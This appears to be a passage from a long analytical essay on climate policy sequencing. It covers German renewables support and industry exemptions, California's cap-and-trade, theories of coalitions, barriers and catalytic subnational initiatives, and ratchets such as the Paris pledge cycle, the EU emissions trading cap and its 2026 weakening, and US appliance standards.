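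About half of the deficit came from an unexpectedly low market price for electricity, which Loreck and colleagues attribute largely to a slump in the price of EU emission permits. Cheaper permits let coal plants sell their power for less, which widened the gap the surcharge had to cover and made the renewable energy law look more expensive.

The government responded by changing how it paid for renewables. Under a 2014 reform, producers sell their electricity on the market and receive a premium that shrinks when market prices rise. From 2017 it set support levels by auction, so that the developers who needed the least support would win. Pahle and colleagues think these reforms were very likely essential for continuing to expand renewable power.

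Events elsewhere suggest that they are right. In Spain, support for renewables fell more slowly than the cost of building them, so investors made very large profits and consumers' costs rose sharply. The government then cut support abruptly. Leipprand and colleagues describe similar episodes in the Czech Republic, Italy and Bulgaria. Some governments changed the terms for plants already running, and the industry lost many jobs. Seven of the people Leipprand and colleagues interviewed, mostly officials, thought that such experiences had turned governments against a stricter European policy. The financial crisis came at about the same time and made the problem worse.

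California made its policies more cost-effective without a crisis. In 2002 it passed a law to cut emissions from new cars through standards for manufacturers. Under its 2006 climate law it added a more flexible rule for fuel suppliers and an economy-wide emissions cap with tradable permits. Pahle and colleagues class this mainly as ratcheting out, which means extending a policy to more sectors or places. It is a weaker example of their cost barrier, since rising costs don't seem to have forced the change.

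### Buying off the opponents

A government can improve the balance of gains and losses by creating supporters, as in the coalition theory, or by reducing opponents' losses. Germany did both, and by 2016 it had exempted more than 2,100 companies, which used about a quarter of the country's electricity, from at least part of the renewables surcharge. In 2013 the lowest reduced rate was 0.05 cents per kilowatt-hour, about a hundredth of the household rate.

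Pahle and colleagues report a widespread view that these exemptions kept the law in place by preventing resistance from heavy industry. In the Czech Republic, which is a rough comparison, energy-intensive companies got no such exemption and lobbied strongly against the country's support for renewables when costs rose. Leipprand and colleagues conclude that being able to compensate opponents is a key condition for a successful sequence.

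But other consumers have to pay what the exempt companies don't. Reduced rates for additional industrial consumption made up 7 percent of the 2013 increase, during a crisis over the cost to consumers. In the formula's terms, Germany lowered the distribution barrier and raised the cost barrier a little. That trade-off was probably worth making in 2013, but it gets worse with each company that joins the list.

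The EU also compensated industry by giving companies many of their emission permits free. Four of Leipprand and colleagues' interviewees said this had shifted industry's lobbying from opposing the scheme to asking for more free permits. Power companies later had to buy their permits at auction, which suggests that a government can withdraw an exemption once it has served its purpose. The EU has since tightened the cap on total emissions, though many industrial firms still receive free permits.

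In California, some of the strongest opposition to tradable permits came from the environmental justice movement, which campaigns against the concentration of pollution in poor and minority neighbourhoods. The movement feared that factories in those neighbourhoods would buy permits and keep polluting. The state later required that a quarter of the revenue from permit auctions go to disadvantaged communities. In 2016 it added a requirement to cut emissions at plants where this would also improve the local air. These conditions make the scheme less efficient because they restrict where the cuts take place, but Pahle and colleagues conjecture that they also make it more durable and easier to tighten.

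### Who can run the policy, and who can block it

In *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Burtraw says that California's Air Resources Board, created in the 1960s, had gained expertise and trust by managing air quality. He considers this instrumental to the state's later carbon permit scheme. The example supports the idea that a modest policy can build skills that are useful later, even though regulators in the 1960s were not preparing for a carbon market.

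Skills don't always lead to stricter policy. Germany set up an emissions trading authority with about 160 staff to run its part of the European permit scheme. According to Pahle and colleagues, the authority has mainly done administrative work and has had little influence on later policy.

A government can also start with a policy that fewer people can block. EU-level taxes need the consent of every member state, which was a decisive reason the EU adopted tradable permits instead of a carbon tax. In Germany, the economics ministry had long been responsible for energy and mostly promoted the interests of established companies. Because German ministries draft the bills in their own fields, it could obstruct a renewable energy bill without a formal veto. In 2002 the environment minister got responsibility for renewables moved to the environment ministry.

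Pahle and colleagues count the transfer as the removal of a barrier. The transfer can't explain the renewable energy law itself, which parliament had passed two years earlier, so the economics ministry evidently couldn't stop a determined majority. But it may have helped with later increases in the targets. The environment ministry later commissioned studies of how Germany could get much of its energy from renewables by mid-century, and these became a reference point in the debate before the 2011 package.

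Evidence from the European permit scheme comes closer to meeting the causal test. At first, each national government decided how many permits to issue to its own industries. Each had a reason to be generous, and together they issued too many. They also found negotiating with their own companies slow and frustrating. When the European Commission proposed a single cap with common rules in 2008, the governments didn't oppose it, which was unusual for a transfer of power to Brussels. "No-one wanted to continue with national allocation," one interviewee told Leipprand and colleagues. National control had stood in the way of a stricter scheme, and governments gave it up because of their experience with the weak one. Seven of the 19 interviewees supported this account. However, Germans were overrepresented in the sample, and people who helped to make a policy may remember the process as more rational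 than it was.

### When other countries benefit

Free riding gets worse if a country's climate policy causes factories to move somewhere with laxer rules. The country then loses jobs without reducing global emissions, a problem economists call leakage. The usual remedies are treaties, payments to reluctant countries, and clubs of countries that penalise outsiders. Governments can also link their carbon markets, as California and Quebec have done.

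Pahle and colleagues also describe a possibility they call "reverse leakage", in which a policy spreads through the same connections that would otherwise undermine it. California's demand for renewable electricity has paid for wind and solar plants in neighbouring states. Federal law also lets California seek permission to set stricter vehicle standards than the national ones, which other states may then copy. California has done this repeatedly, other states have followed, and national standards have become stricter as a result.

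German consumers helped bring down the price of solar panels by buying them when they were expensive. Other countries could then buy cheap panels, which lowered the cost of cutting their own emissions. But German panel makers declined steeply as production became global, and Germany lost part of the industry that might have lobbied for stricter policy at home.

For the 2011 package, Pahle and colleagues describe cheaper technology as very likely essential and progress in international climate negotiations as arguably essential. They also give the environment ministry's studies an important role. These claims are compatible, because the formula requires every barrier to be loose enough. But when several barriers ease in the same few years and the result is a single decision, it is practically impossible to tell which of them had been holding policy back. The German case therefore doesn't meet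 the test's third condition, that the stricter policy followed because the barrier had eased.

### When the first policy's supporters oppose the next one

An early policy can also create a barrier, which is how bad lock-in happens. If a government imposes strict standards only on new power plants, the owners of old plants will fight to keep their exemption. A moderate carbon price makes gas cheaper than coal, so companies build gas plants and pipelines and then have a reason to oppose a price high enough to close them.

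Germany is the most awkward case for the coalition theory. Pahle and colleagues report that renewable energy companies there had become a significant force against stricter carbon pricing. The companies objected to a carbon price that would replace the support they received, because this threatened their business model.

The report calls this evidence anecdotal, and the industry's public statements were more favourable. In July 2017, a month after the report appeared, the German renewable energy federation (BEE) proposed a carbon tax on electricity generation. BEE's *Wirkungsweise und Umsetzung einer CO2-Steuer im Strommarkt* (2017) recommends a tax of €20 per tonne on top of the European permit price, which was then about €5. The tax would replace an existing electricity tax, and the renewable energy law would remain in force.

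The federation explained that a carbon tax would benefit its members by raising the market price of electricity, which would help older plants keep running after their 20 years of guaranteed payments ended. The tax would also reduce the renewables surcharge by about half a cent per kilowatt-hour in 2020 by narrowing the gap between guaranteed and market prices. So companies with guaranteed prices can still have a reason to support a carbon price if they worry about how long voters will keep paying the surcharge.

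By July 2019 the federation wanted a minimum carbon price of €60 per tonne for electricity. It also praised the existing premium for renewables and argued that a carbon price alone would have to be very high to achieve all the necessary cuts (BEE 2019). It still supported carbon pricing in June 2025, when it argued for it in heating (BEE 2025). The federation was asking for both a carbon price and support for renewables, which is consistent with the 2017 report, since that report described resistance to a carbon price *instead of* such support.

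The renewables industry had reason to worry that stronger carbon policy would replace support for renewables. Around 2014, Britain and some other countries offered to accept a strong European emissions target if the EU gave up its separate renewables target. Seven people interviewed by Leipprand and colleagues described a strong rivalry between those working on renewables policy and those working on the permit scheme, which the renewables industry hadn't supported when it began. Leipprand and colleagues conclude that subsidies did help prepare the way for carbon pricing in Europe, but more by making renewables cheaper than by creating a lobby for carbon pricing. The industry came to support carbon pricing late, after its own costs had fallen.

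Whether this is bad lock-in depends on the sequence's goal. Economists generally want to phase out subsidies for a technology once it is mature and let a carbon price take over, and an industry that defends its subsidies makes this harder. If the goal is only a stricter climate policy, Germany could have a rising carbon price while still subsidizing wind and solar power. It would spend more than necessary, which matters mainly if the expense turns voters against the whole policy.

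Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, warn of excess rent capture as well as lock-in. Rent here means profit beyond what investors needed to build. They think governments will have to both combine policies and put them in the right order to avoid dead ends. Spain is an example of how excess profits can harm a policy, and Germany tried to limit them with auctions that made developers compete for support.

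Pahle and colleagues suggest giving technology subsidies an expiry date to guard against lock-in. This is less reliable than it sounds, because American subsidies expired repeatedly and the industry learned to lobby.

They also favour a minimum carbon price, which California has adopted. Under a fixed cap, new wind farms don't necessarily reduce total emissions, because they reduce demand for permits, which lowers the permit price and lets other companies emit more. A minimum price limits how far subsidies for renewables can push the permit price down, so the two policies interfere less with each other. Of these remedies, this one seems the most useful for a sequence because the government can raise the minimum over time without first taking anything away from the renewable energy companies that support the subsidies.

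### How large a carbon price the subsidies leave

Cheaper technology might reduce the carbon price that a country eventually needs. Huilin Luo, Wei Peng and colleagues tested this for the United States in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, using an energy system model that covers each state and runs in five-year steps. They compared a carbon price that starts in 2025 with several policies that begin with subsidies, and calculated the carbon price each would need in 2050 for total emissions over the period to be the same. Peng gives the results in *What About Emissions?*, and the dates come from her slides, *Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization* (Peng, 2026).

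| Subsidies | Carbon price begins | Carbon price needed in 2050, compared with starting in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2030 | 2035 | 11% higher |
| 2020 to 2040 | 2045 | Up to 40% higher |
| 2020, then 2030 to 2040 | 2045 | 67% higher |

The 11 percent figure is for a path that cuts emissions by 80 percent by 2050. In the model, subsidies reduce emissions from energy by 32 percent between 2015 and 2030, or by 24 percent if the government interrupts them. But they make clean energy cheaper without making fossil fuels more expensive, so people keep using a lot of oil and gas. The later carbon price has to reduce that use and also make up for the years without one. If subsidies speed up innovation more than the standard model assumes, the carbon price needed in 2050 is lower.

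The interruption of the subsidies resembles what happened to the Inflation Reduction Act, which Peng describes as an "incomplete sequence". She doubts that a government would impose the very high carbon price that the model then requires, and thinks it would more likely settle for a weaker target.

The model doesn't include politics, so the researchers choose when the carbon price begins, and subsidies can't create a lobby or change a vote. The results therefore can't show whether subsidies make a carbon price easier to adopt, which is the theory's main claim. Peng's slides describe future work that would add this process to the model, with subsidies leading to coalitions that in turn lead to a carbon price.

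They do show how much easier it would have to become. In the invented example, a successful subsidy raised the highest feasible carbon price from €20 to €45. Suppose that €45 would have been enough to meet the country's target if the country had started with a carbon price. With the model's 11 percent increase, it would need about €50 after a decade of subsidies, so the government would fall slightly short even though the subsidy had worked as its designers hoped. After two decades it could need €63.

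The comparison is with a carbon price that begins in 2025 and keeps rising, which the United States didn't adopt and had little prospect of adopting. It therefore doesn't make a case for starting with the carbon price, since a 40 percent higher price later may be acceptable if the alternative is no carbon price at all.

The same carbon price may also be easier to bear after a period of subsidies. Someone who drives an electric car and heats their home with a heat pump pays little of a carbon tax on petrol and gas, so they have less reason to vote against it. But people in the model continue to use oil and gas, which implies that many would still pay the tax and that the companies selling those fuels would still be large enough to campaign against it.

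## How small initiatives change norms, skills and alliances elsewhere

Cities, companies and charities can't impose a national carbon price, but they have started thousands of smaller climate initiatives. Few of these cut emissions much by themselves. Bernstein and Hoffmann (2018), in *The politics of decarbonization and the catalytic impact of subnational climate experiments*, argue that such an initiative may matter more for its catalytic effect, the change it causes beyond its direct results. For example, a city that requires efficient buildings gives its architects practice in designing them, and those architects may later work in cities without such a rule.

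The obstacle is carbon lock-in, the way that technologies, habits, institutions and interests keep people using fossil fuels. A city's streets may suit cars, its residents may be used to driving, and its officials may know more about roads than about tramways. Something similar happens at the national level, and each level makes the other harder to change. By the same logic, a change in one city might make change easier elsewhere.

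They call the initiatives "experiments", although few involve a control group. They use the word to mean a deliberate attempt to steer people away from fossil fuels in some place, market or practice. An experiment can be as narrow as LED street lighting or as broad as a province's renewable energy policy.

### Norms, skills and alliances

*Normalization* is a shift in what people regard as appropriate behaviour. Campaigners can bring it about by argument, but Bernstein and Hoffmann also think that people come to accept what they and their neighbours routinely do. Their example is Waterfront Toronto, the body redeveloping the city's lakeshore, which writes minimum green standards into its agreements with developers. It has no authority over private land across the street, but developers there compete for the same buyers. One interviewee says this is "really pushing the market towards higher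 performing green buildings", though the paper doesn't count how many such buildings there are.

CDP, an organisation that asks companies to disclose their emissions, provides a weaker example. Companies including Microsoft and Exxon have started to assume a future carbon price in their business planning. Bernstein and Hoffmann think this creates political support for a real one, but a company might also plan for a carbon price to protect itself from a policy it opposes.

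*Capacity building* increases people's ability to act, through money, training, expertise or new institutions. C40, a network of large cities, set up an Electric Vehicle Network that tells city officials about the benefits of electric cars and encourages them to build enough chargers to create local demand. Skills can also move between levels of government. A California registry developed methods for counting greenhouse gas emissions, then supplied expertise to other governments, including Brazil's.

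*Coalition building* creates and connects groups that support a change, and wins over or weakens its opponents. In Meckling and colleagues' account, subsidies do this, but people can also build a coalition by making introductions. The Climate Group, a non-profit organisation, started a programme called SMART 2020 with technology companies whose products could help cities cut emissions. When it found no demand for the products, it recruited city officials and introduced them to the companies. Critics then organised against "smart cities" as undemocratic, and the programme's supporters partly absorbed them by paying more attention to citizens.

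### How an initiative spreads and lasts

These changes can help an initiative scale, which it can do in several ways. *Simple* scaling is growth in members, resources, territory or activities. C40, for example, began as the C20 and had 83 cities by the time of the paper. In *self-organized* scaling, one initiative creates an opening for others that complement it. Once companies were selling carbon offsets, other organisations set up registries to record them and standards to judge them.

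*Modular* scaling is the deliberate copying of an initiative in a new setting. Bernstein and Hoffmann (2019) report that feed-in tariffs spread from 2 adopters in 1990 to 69 in 2013, partly because other governments imitated Germany. The evidence of imitation is strongest in Europe, but an EU directive also required governments there to set targets for renewable electricity, so some might have adopted a tariff without Germany's example.

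An initiative can spread quickly and then collapse. Bernstein and Hoffmann therefore list four processes of entrenchment, mostly following Levin and colleagues. Their cases include something that fits each process.

| Process | What happens | An example that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate lock-in | The measure is durable from the start | A legislature passes a law |
| Self-reinforcement | Reversing the measure costs more as time passes | Manufacturers reorganise their dealings with suppliers around carbon footprints |
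| Positive feedback | People outside the original target group join, which reinforces the choice of those inside it | Developers on private land match Waterfront Toronto's standards |
| Increasing returns | Participants benefit more as time passes or as others join | Each new registry or standard makes the offset market more useful to traders |

People can also organise against an initiative that costs them money, as they did in Toronto. The city's Toronto Green Standard for new buildings applied well beyond the waterfront. Corporate Knights' *Ontario's Bill 98 strikes a final blow to Toronto's green building policies* (2026) credits the standard with encouraging developers to make projects more energy-efficient. But the Residential Construction Council of Ontario sued the city over the standard, and some development groups complained that local green rules raised costs, according to CKPG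 Today.

The province took the builders' side. The Narwhal reports that the province passed Bill 17 and said the law made the mandatory parts of the standard unenforceable. The city disagreed. In May 2026 Ontario passed Bill 98, the *Building Homes and Improving Transportation Infrastructure Act, 2026*, which spells out that a city's environmental standards fall under the provincial limits on local building rules. So a higher level of government could still fairly easily remove a standard that had changed how developers built. Waterfront Toronto's rules may last longer because they are part of its agreements with developers.

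### Why spreading and lasting are not enough

Bernstein and Hoffmann describe three trajectories that a city, market or practice can follow after an initiative begins. The initiative may *reinforce* carbon lock-in by having no effect or making matters worse. It may *improve* the existing system by cutting emissions while leaving fossil fuels at its centre. Or it may *transform* the system by moving it away from fossil fuels altogether.

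They describe scaling and entrenchment as "necessary, but not sufficient" for transformation. The "necessary" part is close to true by definition, since a society can't have given up fossil fuels unless some alternative has spread and lasted. The "not sufficient" part is more useful, because it means a popular and durable initiative can leave the old system in place.

Bernstein and Hoffmann's example of reinforcement is Colorado's New Energy Economy, a set of state policies that began in 2007 with wind and solar power. Environmentalists, some rural landowners and unions supported it. Governor Bill Ritter needed more allies to protect the programme and raise the state's renewable energy requirement from 10 to 30 percent, so he sought them in the natural gas industry, which had different interests from coal. By their account, the programme was treating natural gas as renewable by 2009.

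The strategy worked in the sense that the programme survived an election. Gas also emits less carbon dioxide than coal when burned. But the programme had helped make gas production a key part of the state's economy, and gas companies have no reason to support a later policy that would close them down. Bernstein and Hoffmann can't decide whether this counts as reinforcement or as improvement at best. They also mention the hopeful view that an alliance with the gas industry could lead to stronger action sooner.

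The example of improvement comes from the Carbon Trust, which the British government set up in 2001 and which Bernstein and Hoffmann describe in their book chapter *Decarbonisation*. The Trust developed a method for calculating the emissions from making and transporting a product, so that shops could put the figure on a label. It expected shoppers to choose products with lower figures, which would force manufacturers to cut emissions. Tesco, a supermarket chain, promised to label all 70,000 of its products.

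Shoppers took little notice of the carbon labels. Companies complained about the cost of calculating their products' emissions, and in 2012 Tesco dropped the labels, partly because too few other retailers had joined. But companies had learned from the calculations where their emissions came from, and some began to manage those emissions. One manufacturer held "supplier summits" to find improvements. Organisations in France, Japan, Korea, Quebec and Thailand drew on the calculation method for their own schemes, and it also influenced an international standard.

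The initiative therefore failed at its stated purpose but still had a catalytic effect. Bernstein and Hoffmann class it as improvement because the management practices that saved money seem to have lasted, but not the goal of cutting emissions. Even this is uncertain, because their evidence that British companies and suppliers changed their practices comes largely from a 2008 Carbon Trust brochure, which can't show what those companies were doing after the labels failed.

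### What became of Copenhagen

Bernstein and Hoffmann use Copenhagen as their example of possible transformation. In 2009 the city announced a goal of making all of Copenhagen, not just the municipal government, carbon neutral by 2025. It told businesses that a green city meant economic growth and told residents that sustainable living was the good life. It also promoted its approach abroad, for instance through a 2014 agreement to set up a hub for Danish clean technology in New York. Bernstein and Hoffmann thought success abroad made the goal seem more normal at home, which helped to entrench it.

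The city missed the target. It had expected to cut emissions from its waste-burning plant by recycling more plastic, but *Net zero* (Christiansen and Hougaard, 2022) reports that by 2021 it was still 430,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide short. The city proposed to remove 390,000 of these by capturing carbon at the plant. In August 2022 the company that runs the plant announced that it didn't qualify for national funding, and the city gave up on meeting the target by 2025. A change in local norms couldn't alter the funding rules, so Pahle and colleagues' idea of a barrier explains this failure better.

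Another problem for the normalization story is that Hansen (2022), drawing on interviews with 32 key people in Copenhagen, found that the city had favoured innovation over mobilising citizens to change their behaviour. In *Copenhagen CO2 neutrality in 2025*, he concluded that this approach would not be enough for neutrality by 2025.

Still, the City of Copenhagen's *CPH Climate Strategy 2035* (2026) reports that emissions fell by about 80 percent from their 2010 level and that the energy supply is almost free of fossil fuels. Every Danish municipality has set its own target since Copenhagen began work on its plan. The city takes some credit for this, though national policy might also explain it. After missing its target, the city adopted a more demanding one, to remove more greenhouse gas than it emits by 2035, which suggests that the norm survived the failure.

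Copenhagen is hard to fit into the three trajectories. It has largely replaced fossil fuels in power and heating, which goes well beyond improvement. But without new measures, the city would still emit about 500,000 tonnes in 2035, mainly from burning waste and from transport. It needs large-scale carbon capture to get below zero, and it also wants to burn less of the biomass that replaced coal. By the new strategy's estimate, residents' consumption causes about 10 tonnes of emissions per person worldwide, compared with 1.2 tonnes inside the city.

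### How to tell this account from the others

The coalition, barrier and catalytic accounts can all explain why a subsidy for solar power might lead to a carbon price, so such a case doesn't help us choose between them. They differ more in what evidence would count against them.

| Account | What it predicts that the others don't | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coalitions | Companies that gained from the first policy campaign for a stricter one | They defend only their own subsidies, or governments adopt carbon prices just as often without them |
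| Barriers | Policy becomes stricter only after the tightest barrier eases | Policy becomes stricter while that barrier stays where it was |
| Catalytic effects | Practices change among people whom the initiative neither paid nor bound | Only people and places already inclined to act take it up |

The coalition account gives no reason to expect much from the Carbon Trust's labels, because they created no industry that depended on climate policy for its profits. This makes them a good case for Bernstein and Hoffmann. Under the barrier account, the new accounting skills can count as progress on institutions, but Pahle and colleagues would also look for a stricter policy that resulted from them. Bernstein and Hoffmann count the change in company practice by itself. This lets them notice effects that the others miss, but it also makes it easier to call an initiative a success.

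Evidence from the American states is less encouraging. *Climate Governance and Federalism in the United States* concludes that state climate policies have faced lasting limits in spreading to other regions and influencing federal policy. Trachtman (2019), in *Building Climate Policy in the States*, found that states under Democratic control had made most of the progress, while Republican states had generally made none and had sometimes weakened their policies. This suggests that initiatives spread mainly to places that already wanted them.

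Trachtman nevertheless thinks that a policy can affect politically unfriendly places through markets. For example, California's demand for renewable electricity seems to have encouraged wind farms in Wyoming, whose owners then have a reason to lobby in that conservative state. The coalition mechanism can thus work across a border without anyone in Wyoming changing their norms. Trachtman cautions that the evidence for many such effects was only "qualitative and anecdotal", but adds that they are hard to measure and may exist even though nobody has shown them.

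### Whether anyone can tell in advance

The main weakness of the framework is that it can't predict which trajectory a city's initiative will start. Bernstein and Hoffmann admit this and say their framework is not a recipe. The Carbon Trust case shows how much a forecast may have to change. The design of the labels suggested improvement, their failure in the shops would have suggested reinforcement, and later changes in company practice pointed to improvement again. Bernstein and Hoffmann propose reasoning forward, as Levin and colleagues recommend, and revising the forecast by asking whether the initiative has gained members, inspired imitators or become harder to reverse. The answers can show scaling and entrenchment, but by Bernstein and Hoffmann's own argument these are compatible with all three trajectories.

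They also cannot learn the warning signs from past successes. They had no case of large-scale decarbonization to compare with the failures, so they describe research on the subject as "analytically speculative".

In their 2019 paper they add the idea of a threshold, adapted from research on poverty traps. Let *x* be a place's current level of decarbonization and *f(x)* the level it can expect to reach later if nobody intervenes again. If *f(x)* is less than *x*, the place slides back towards fossil fuels, and if it is greater, the place keeps decarbonizing. The threshold is the value of *x* above which a place starts to move forward instead of sliding back.

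They also describe a "double trap", in which a place that gets past one threshold stops before the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has thresholds at 30 and 70 percent electric cars, and that between them the share tends to settle at 50 percent. A subsidy that raises the share to 20 percent and then ends has little lasting effect. If the subsidy raises it to 40 percent instead, the share continues to 50 percent and stops there. Petrol cars disappear only if a policy gets the share past 70 percent.

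Thresholds are a problem for a gradual sequence. In Pahle and colleagues' formula, a government that eases a barrier can build on that progress later, but with a threshold, a modest policy may lose its gains before the next one arrives. Ontario is an example. In March 2018 Bernstein and Hoffmann described how the carbon markets of California and Quebec had reinforced each other and helped Ontario develop one to join them. Later that year Ontario elected a Conservative government, which pulled out. The new government took advantage of anger about earlier energy policies, which had put wind turbines in rural areas and raised household bills.

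But it is too easy to say afterwards that Ontario was below its threshold. A prediction would require measuring the threshold beforehand, and the 2019 paper leaves the choice of indicators to future work. Norway shows the difficulty. In 2017, 39 percent of cars sold there were electric or hybrid, but total transport emissions had risen and many electric cars were a household's second car, so Bernstein and Hoffmann couldn't say whether Norway was stuck. Nearly all new cars sold there are now electric, so the car market, at least, wasn't stuck.

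They returned to the problem in a chapter in *Part V* of a book by Tobin, Paterson and VanDeveer (2025). They now warn against seeking stability too early, since a policy may be stable because it threatens nobody. Toyota, for example, pioneered hybrid cars, invested heavily in them, and then lobbied against requirements to sell fully electric ones. Their advice is to entrench the goal and leave the means open to argument. They cite research which found that feedback had strengthened the EU's emissions trading system but weakened support for the broader aim of cutting emissions.

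This advice would help a government avoid making the wrong policy permanent, but it doesn't identify the right one. They come closest when they claim that initiatives that also address justice, equity and democracy are more likely to spread and last. They cite their 2018 and 2019 papers for this, but neither tests it. Even if the claim is true, it only predicts whether initiatives will spread and last. Colorado's programme did both well enough to survive an election, while making the state more dependent on gas.

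## What keeps a policy from being loosened again

A ratchet is an arrangement that makes a policy easier to tighten than to loosen. People who write about climate policy use the word for at least four things. The Paris Agreement asks countries to revisit their pledges every five years and go further each time. The European Union has already set in law how its emissions cap will fall each year. Some statutes forbid an agency to weaken a standard once it has set one. And a policy can gain support over time, which makes it harder to loosen even though no rule forbids it. Different people can undo each kind of ratchet, and some kinds are much harder to undo than others.

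### Pledges that are supposed to grow

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target for cutting emissions and submits a new one every five years. Each new target "will represent a progression" beyond the last. Two years before each round, governments assess how far they collectively fall short of the agreement's goals.

Under the Paris Agreement, fear of embarrassment is the main thing keeping a government from weakening its pledge. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, calls the agreement "a meager pact whose core emissions-reduction stipulations are non-binding". The committee that oversees compliance can't punish anyone, and a government can leave with a year's notice. It can also weaken a pledge quietly. In 2020 Brazil kept its percentage target for 2030 but applied it to a higher estimate of its past emissions, which allowed it to emit more. It later reversed the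 change.

Only about a dozen of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement met the February 2025 deadline for submitting their 2035 emissions targets. About 120 had submitted one by the end of the UN climate conference in Brazil that November. China promised an absolute cut in emissions for the first time, to between 7 and 10 percent below their peak. The UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if every country kept its pledges, down from its estimate of 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier. But about 0.1°C of that improvement came from a change in method, and the American withdrawal from the agreement would cancel another 0.1°C.

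In December 2024 the Biden administration pledged to cut American emissions to 61 to 66 percent below their 2005 level by 2035, which was stricter than its pledge for 2030. A month later Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The United States had followed the rule that each pledge should be stricter than the last, but the rule made no difference. The pledge cycle eventually gets most governments to set a stricter target, but it gives them little reason to act on it.

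### A cut that happens unless someone stops it

The EU's emissions trading system caps emissions from power stations, heavy industry and some transport, which together produce about 40 percent of the EU's total. The law lowers the cap each year by a percentage of a baseline, roughly the number of permits issued per year in 2008–12. Because the baseline is fixed, the cap falls by a similar number of tonnes every year until it reaches zero.

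Under the Paris Agreement, governments have to make a new decision every five years for anything to get stricter. The EU cap gets stricter if they do nothing, and they have also raised the rate several times:

| Years | Yearly cut, as a share of the baseline | Year of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–20 | 1.74% | 2009 |
| 2021–23 | 2.2% | 2018 |
| 2024–27 | 4.3% | 2023 |
| 2028 onwards | 4.4% | 2023 |

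Leipprand and colleagues' account suggests that the increase from 1.74 to 2.2 percent was easier because the scheme had been so weak. After the financial crisis and an influx of cheap foreign credits, companies held about 2 billion surplus permits, and the price was low. Four interviewees said the low price helped the case for reform. It contradicted industry's warnings about ruinous costs and showed that the scheme wasn't achieving much.

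The EU then repaired the scheme in small steps. In 2013 it postponed the sale of 900 million permits. In 2015 it agreed to set up a reserve that would withdraw permits from the market, at a rate of 12 percent, whenever the number in circulation exceeded 833 million. Central and Eastern European governments had enough votes to block this, but dropped their opposition when the others agreed to let them contribute fewer permits. The reserve probably did little to tighten the scheme at first, but once it existed, governments could strengthen it by changing a number. In 2018 they doubled the rate to 24 percent for five years, arranged to cancel some of the permits in the reserve, and raised the yearly cut to 2.2 percent.

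Two interviewees thought the system had a "built-in ratcheting-up dynamic" because the cap follows from the EU's international commitments. If governments loosened the cap, they would have to ask for bigger cuts from sectors outside the system, such as homes and cars. Another interviewee pointed out that a single EU-wide cap is less vulnerable when one country elects a government that dislikes it. The system also had a growing community of officials, analysts and company specialists who wanted it to work.

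Money for national treasuries may also have helped. Five of the interviewees thought that finance ministers were becoming supporters as permit auctions raised more revenue, while six thought the effect was small. The revenue was fairly modest then, but it reached about €43 billion in 2025 (Dwyer 2026, *Q&A*), so finance ministers are probably more attached to the scheme now.

### The EU slows the cut

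The price of a permit rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80, and political opposition to the system grew. In March 2026 ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, told the European Commission in a letter that the system was an "existential risk" to important industries. Italy had already asked the EU to suspend it. Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries asked the Commission to resist "gutting" it.

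Opponents also had a date to organise around. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* explains that the law required the Commission to report on the system by July 2026 and, where appropriate, propose changes. Leipprand and colleagues count such reviews among the scheme's strengths because they let governments tighten a policy as they learn, but governments can just as easily use a review to loosen it.

On 17 July the Commission proposed to lower the yearly cut to 3.7 percent for 2031–35 and 1.7 percent for 2036–40. Over the decade, that would remove permits equal to 27 percent of the baseline, compared with 44 percent at the present rate if that many permits were left. Agence Europe reports that the industrial plants in the system would be almost fully decarbonised around 2048 instead of 2039. WWF, an environmental group, estimates that the proposal would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions,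 and a Green member of the European Parliament puts the figure at about 1.4 billion.

The Commission also proposed other relief. Companies that compete with imports subject to the EU's new carbon border charge would keep receiving some free permits until 2038, four years longer than planned. The reserve would go back to withdrawing 12 percent. In exchange, companies would have to invest in cutting their emissions, and the system would extend to waste incinerators, smaller ships and more international flights. The EU would thus broaden the system while tightening it more slowly.

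Whether this counts as slipping is debatable. The cap would still fall every year, and until 2035 it would fall at a higher rate than at any time before 2024. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) defends the change on the grounds that the present rate would bring the cap to zero around 2040, which is more than EU climate law requires. But the same document notes that many investment decisions already factor in the expected carbon price. If a company built a cleaner steelworks because it trusted the 2023 schedule, it would lose some of its advantage over a company that waited.

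Smaller concessions had begun before the proposal and continued after it. In June, governments approved new rules for sharing out free permits only after the Commission promised industry more of them (Makuch, 2026, *EU countries back controversial ETS benchmark update after concessions*). In October, negotiators agreed to raise the threshold above which permits in the reserve are cancelled from 400 million to 700 million. A leaked compromise in November contained further concessions on free permits and foreign credits, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

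In December the European Parliament's environment committee pushed back a little, voting 54 to 31 for a schedule that would remove about 30 percent of the baseline over the decade (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030*, 2026). The argument is now over whether to remove 27 or 30 percent, and the committee isn't defending the existing schedule.

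Loosening this ratchet requires a proposal from the Commission, the agreement of most governments and a majority in Parliament. EU leaders hope to finish by the end of March 2027, but even then the slower cut would not start until 2031. This slow process gives the policy's defenders several chances to intervene.

### Laws that forbid weakening

Legislators can also let an agency tighten a standard but not relax it. American law has done this for household appliances since 1987. In its last days in January 2001, the Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be 30 percent more efficient. The Bush administration tried to lower this to 20 percent. Environmental groups and several states sued, and in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the law didn't allow the change, so the stricter standard took effect.

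A ban like this lasts only as long as the legislature wants it to. In December 2024 the Energy Department adopted a standard for tankless gas water heaters, and in May 2025 Congress cancelled it with a resolution that needed only a simple majority in each house. The procedure Congress used, which applies to recent regulations, also forbids the agency to issue a substantially similar one later. Congress in effect reversed the ratchet, since the department now needs a new law before it can tighten the standard.

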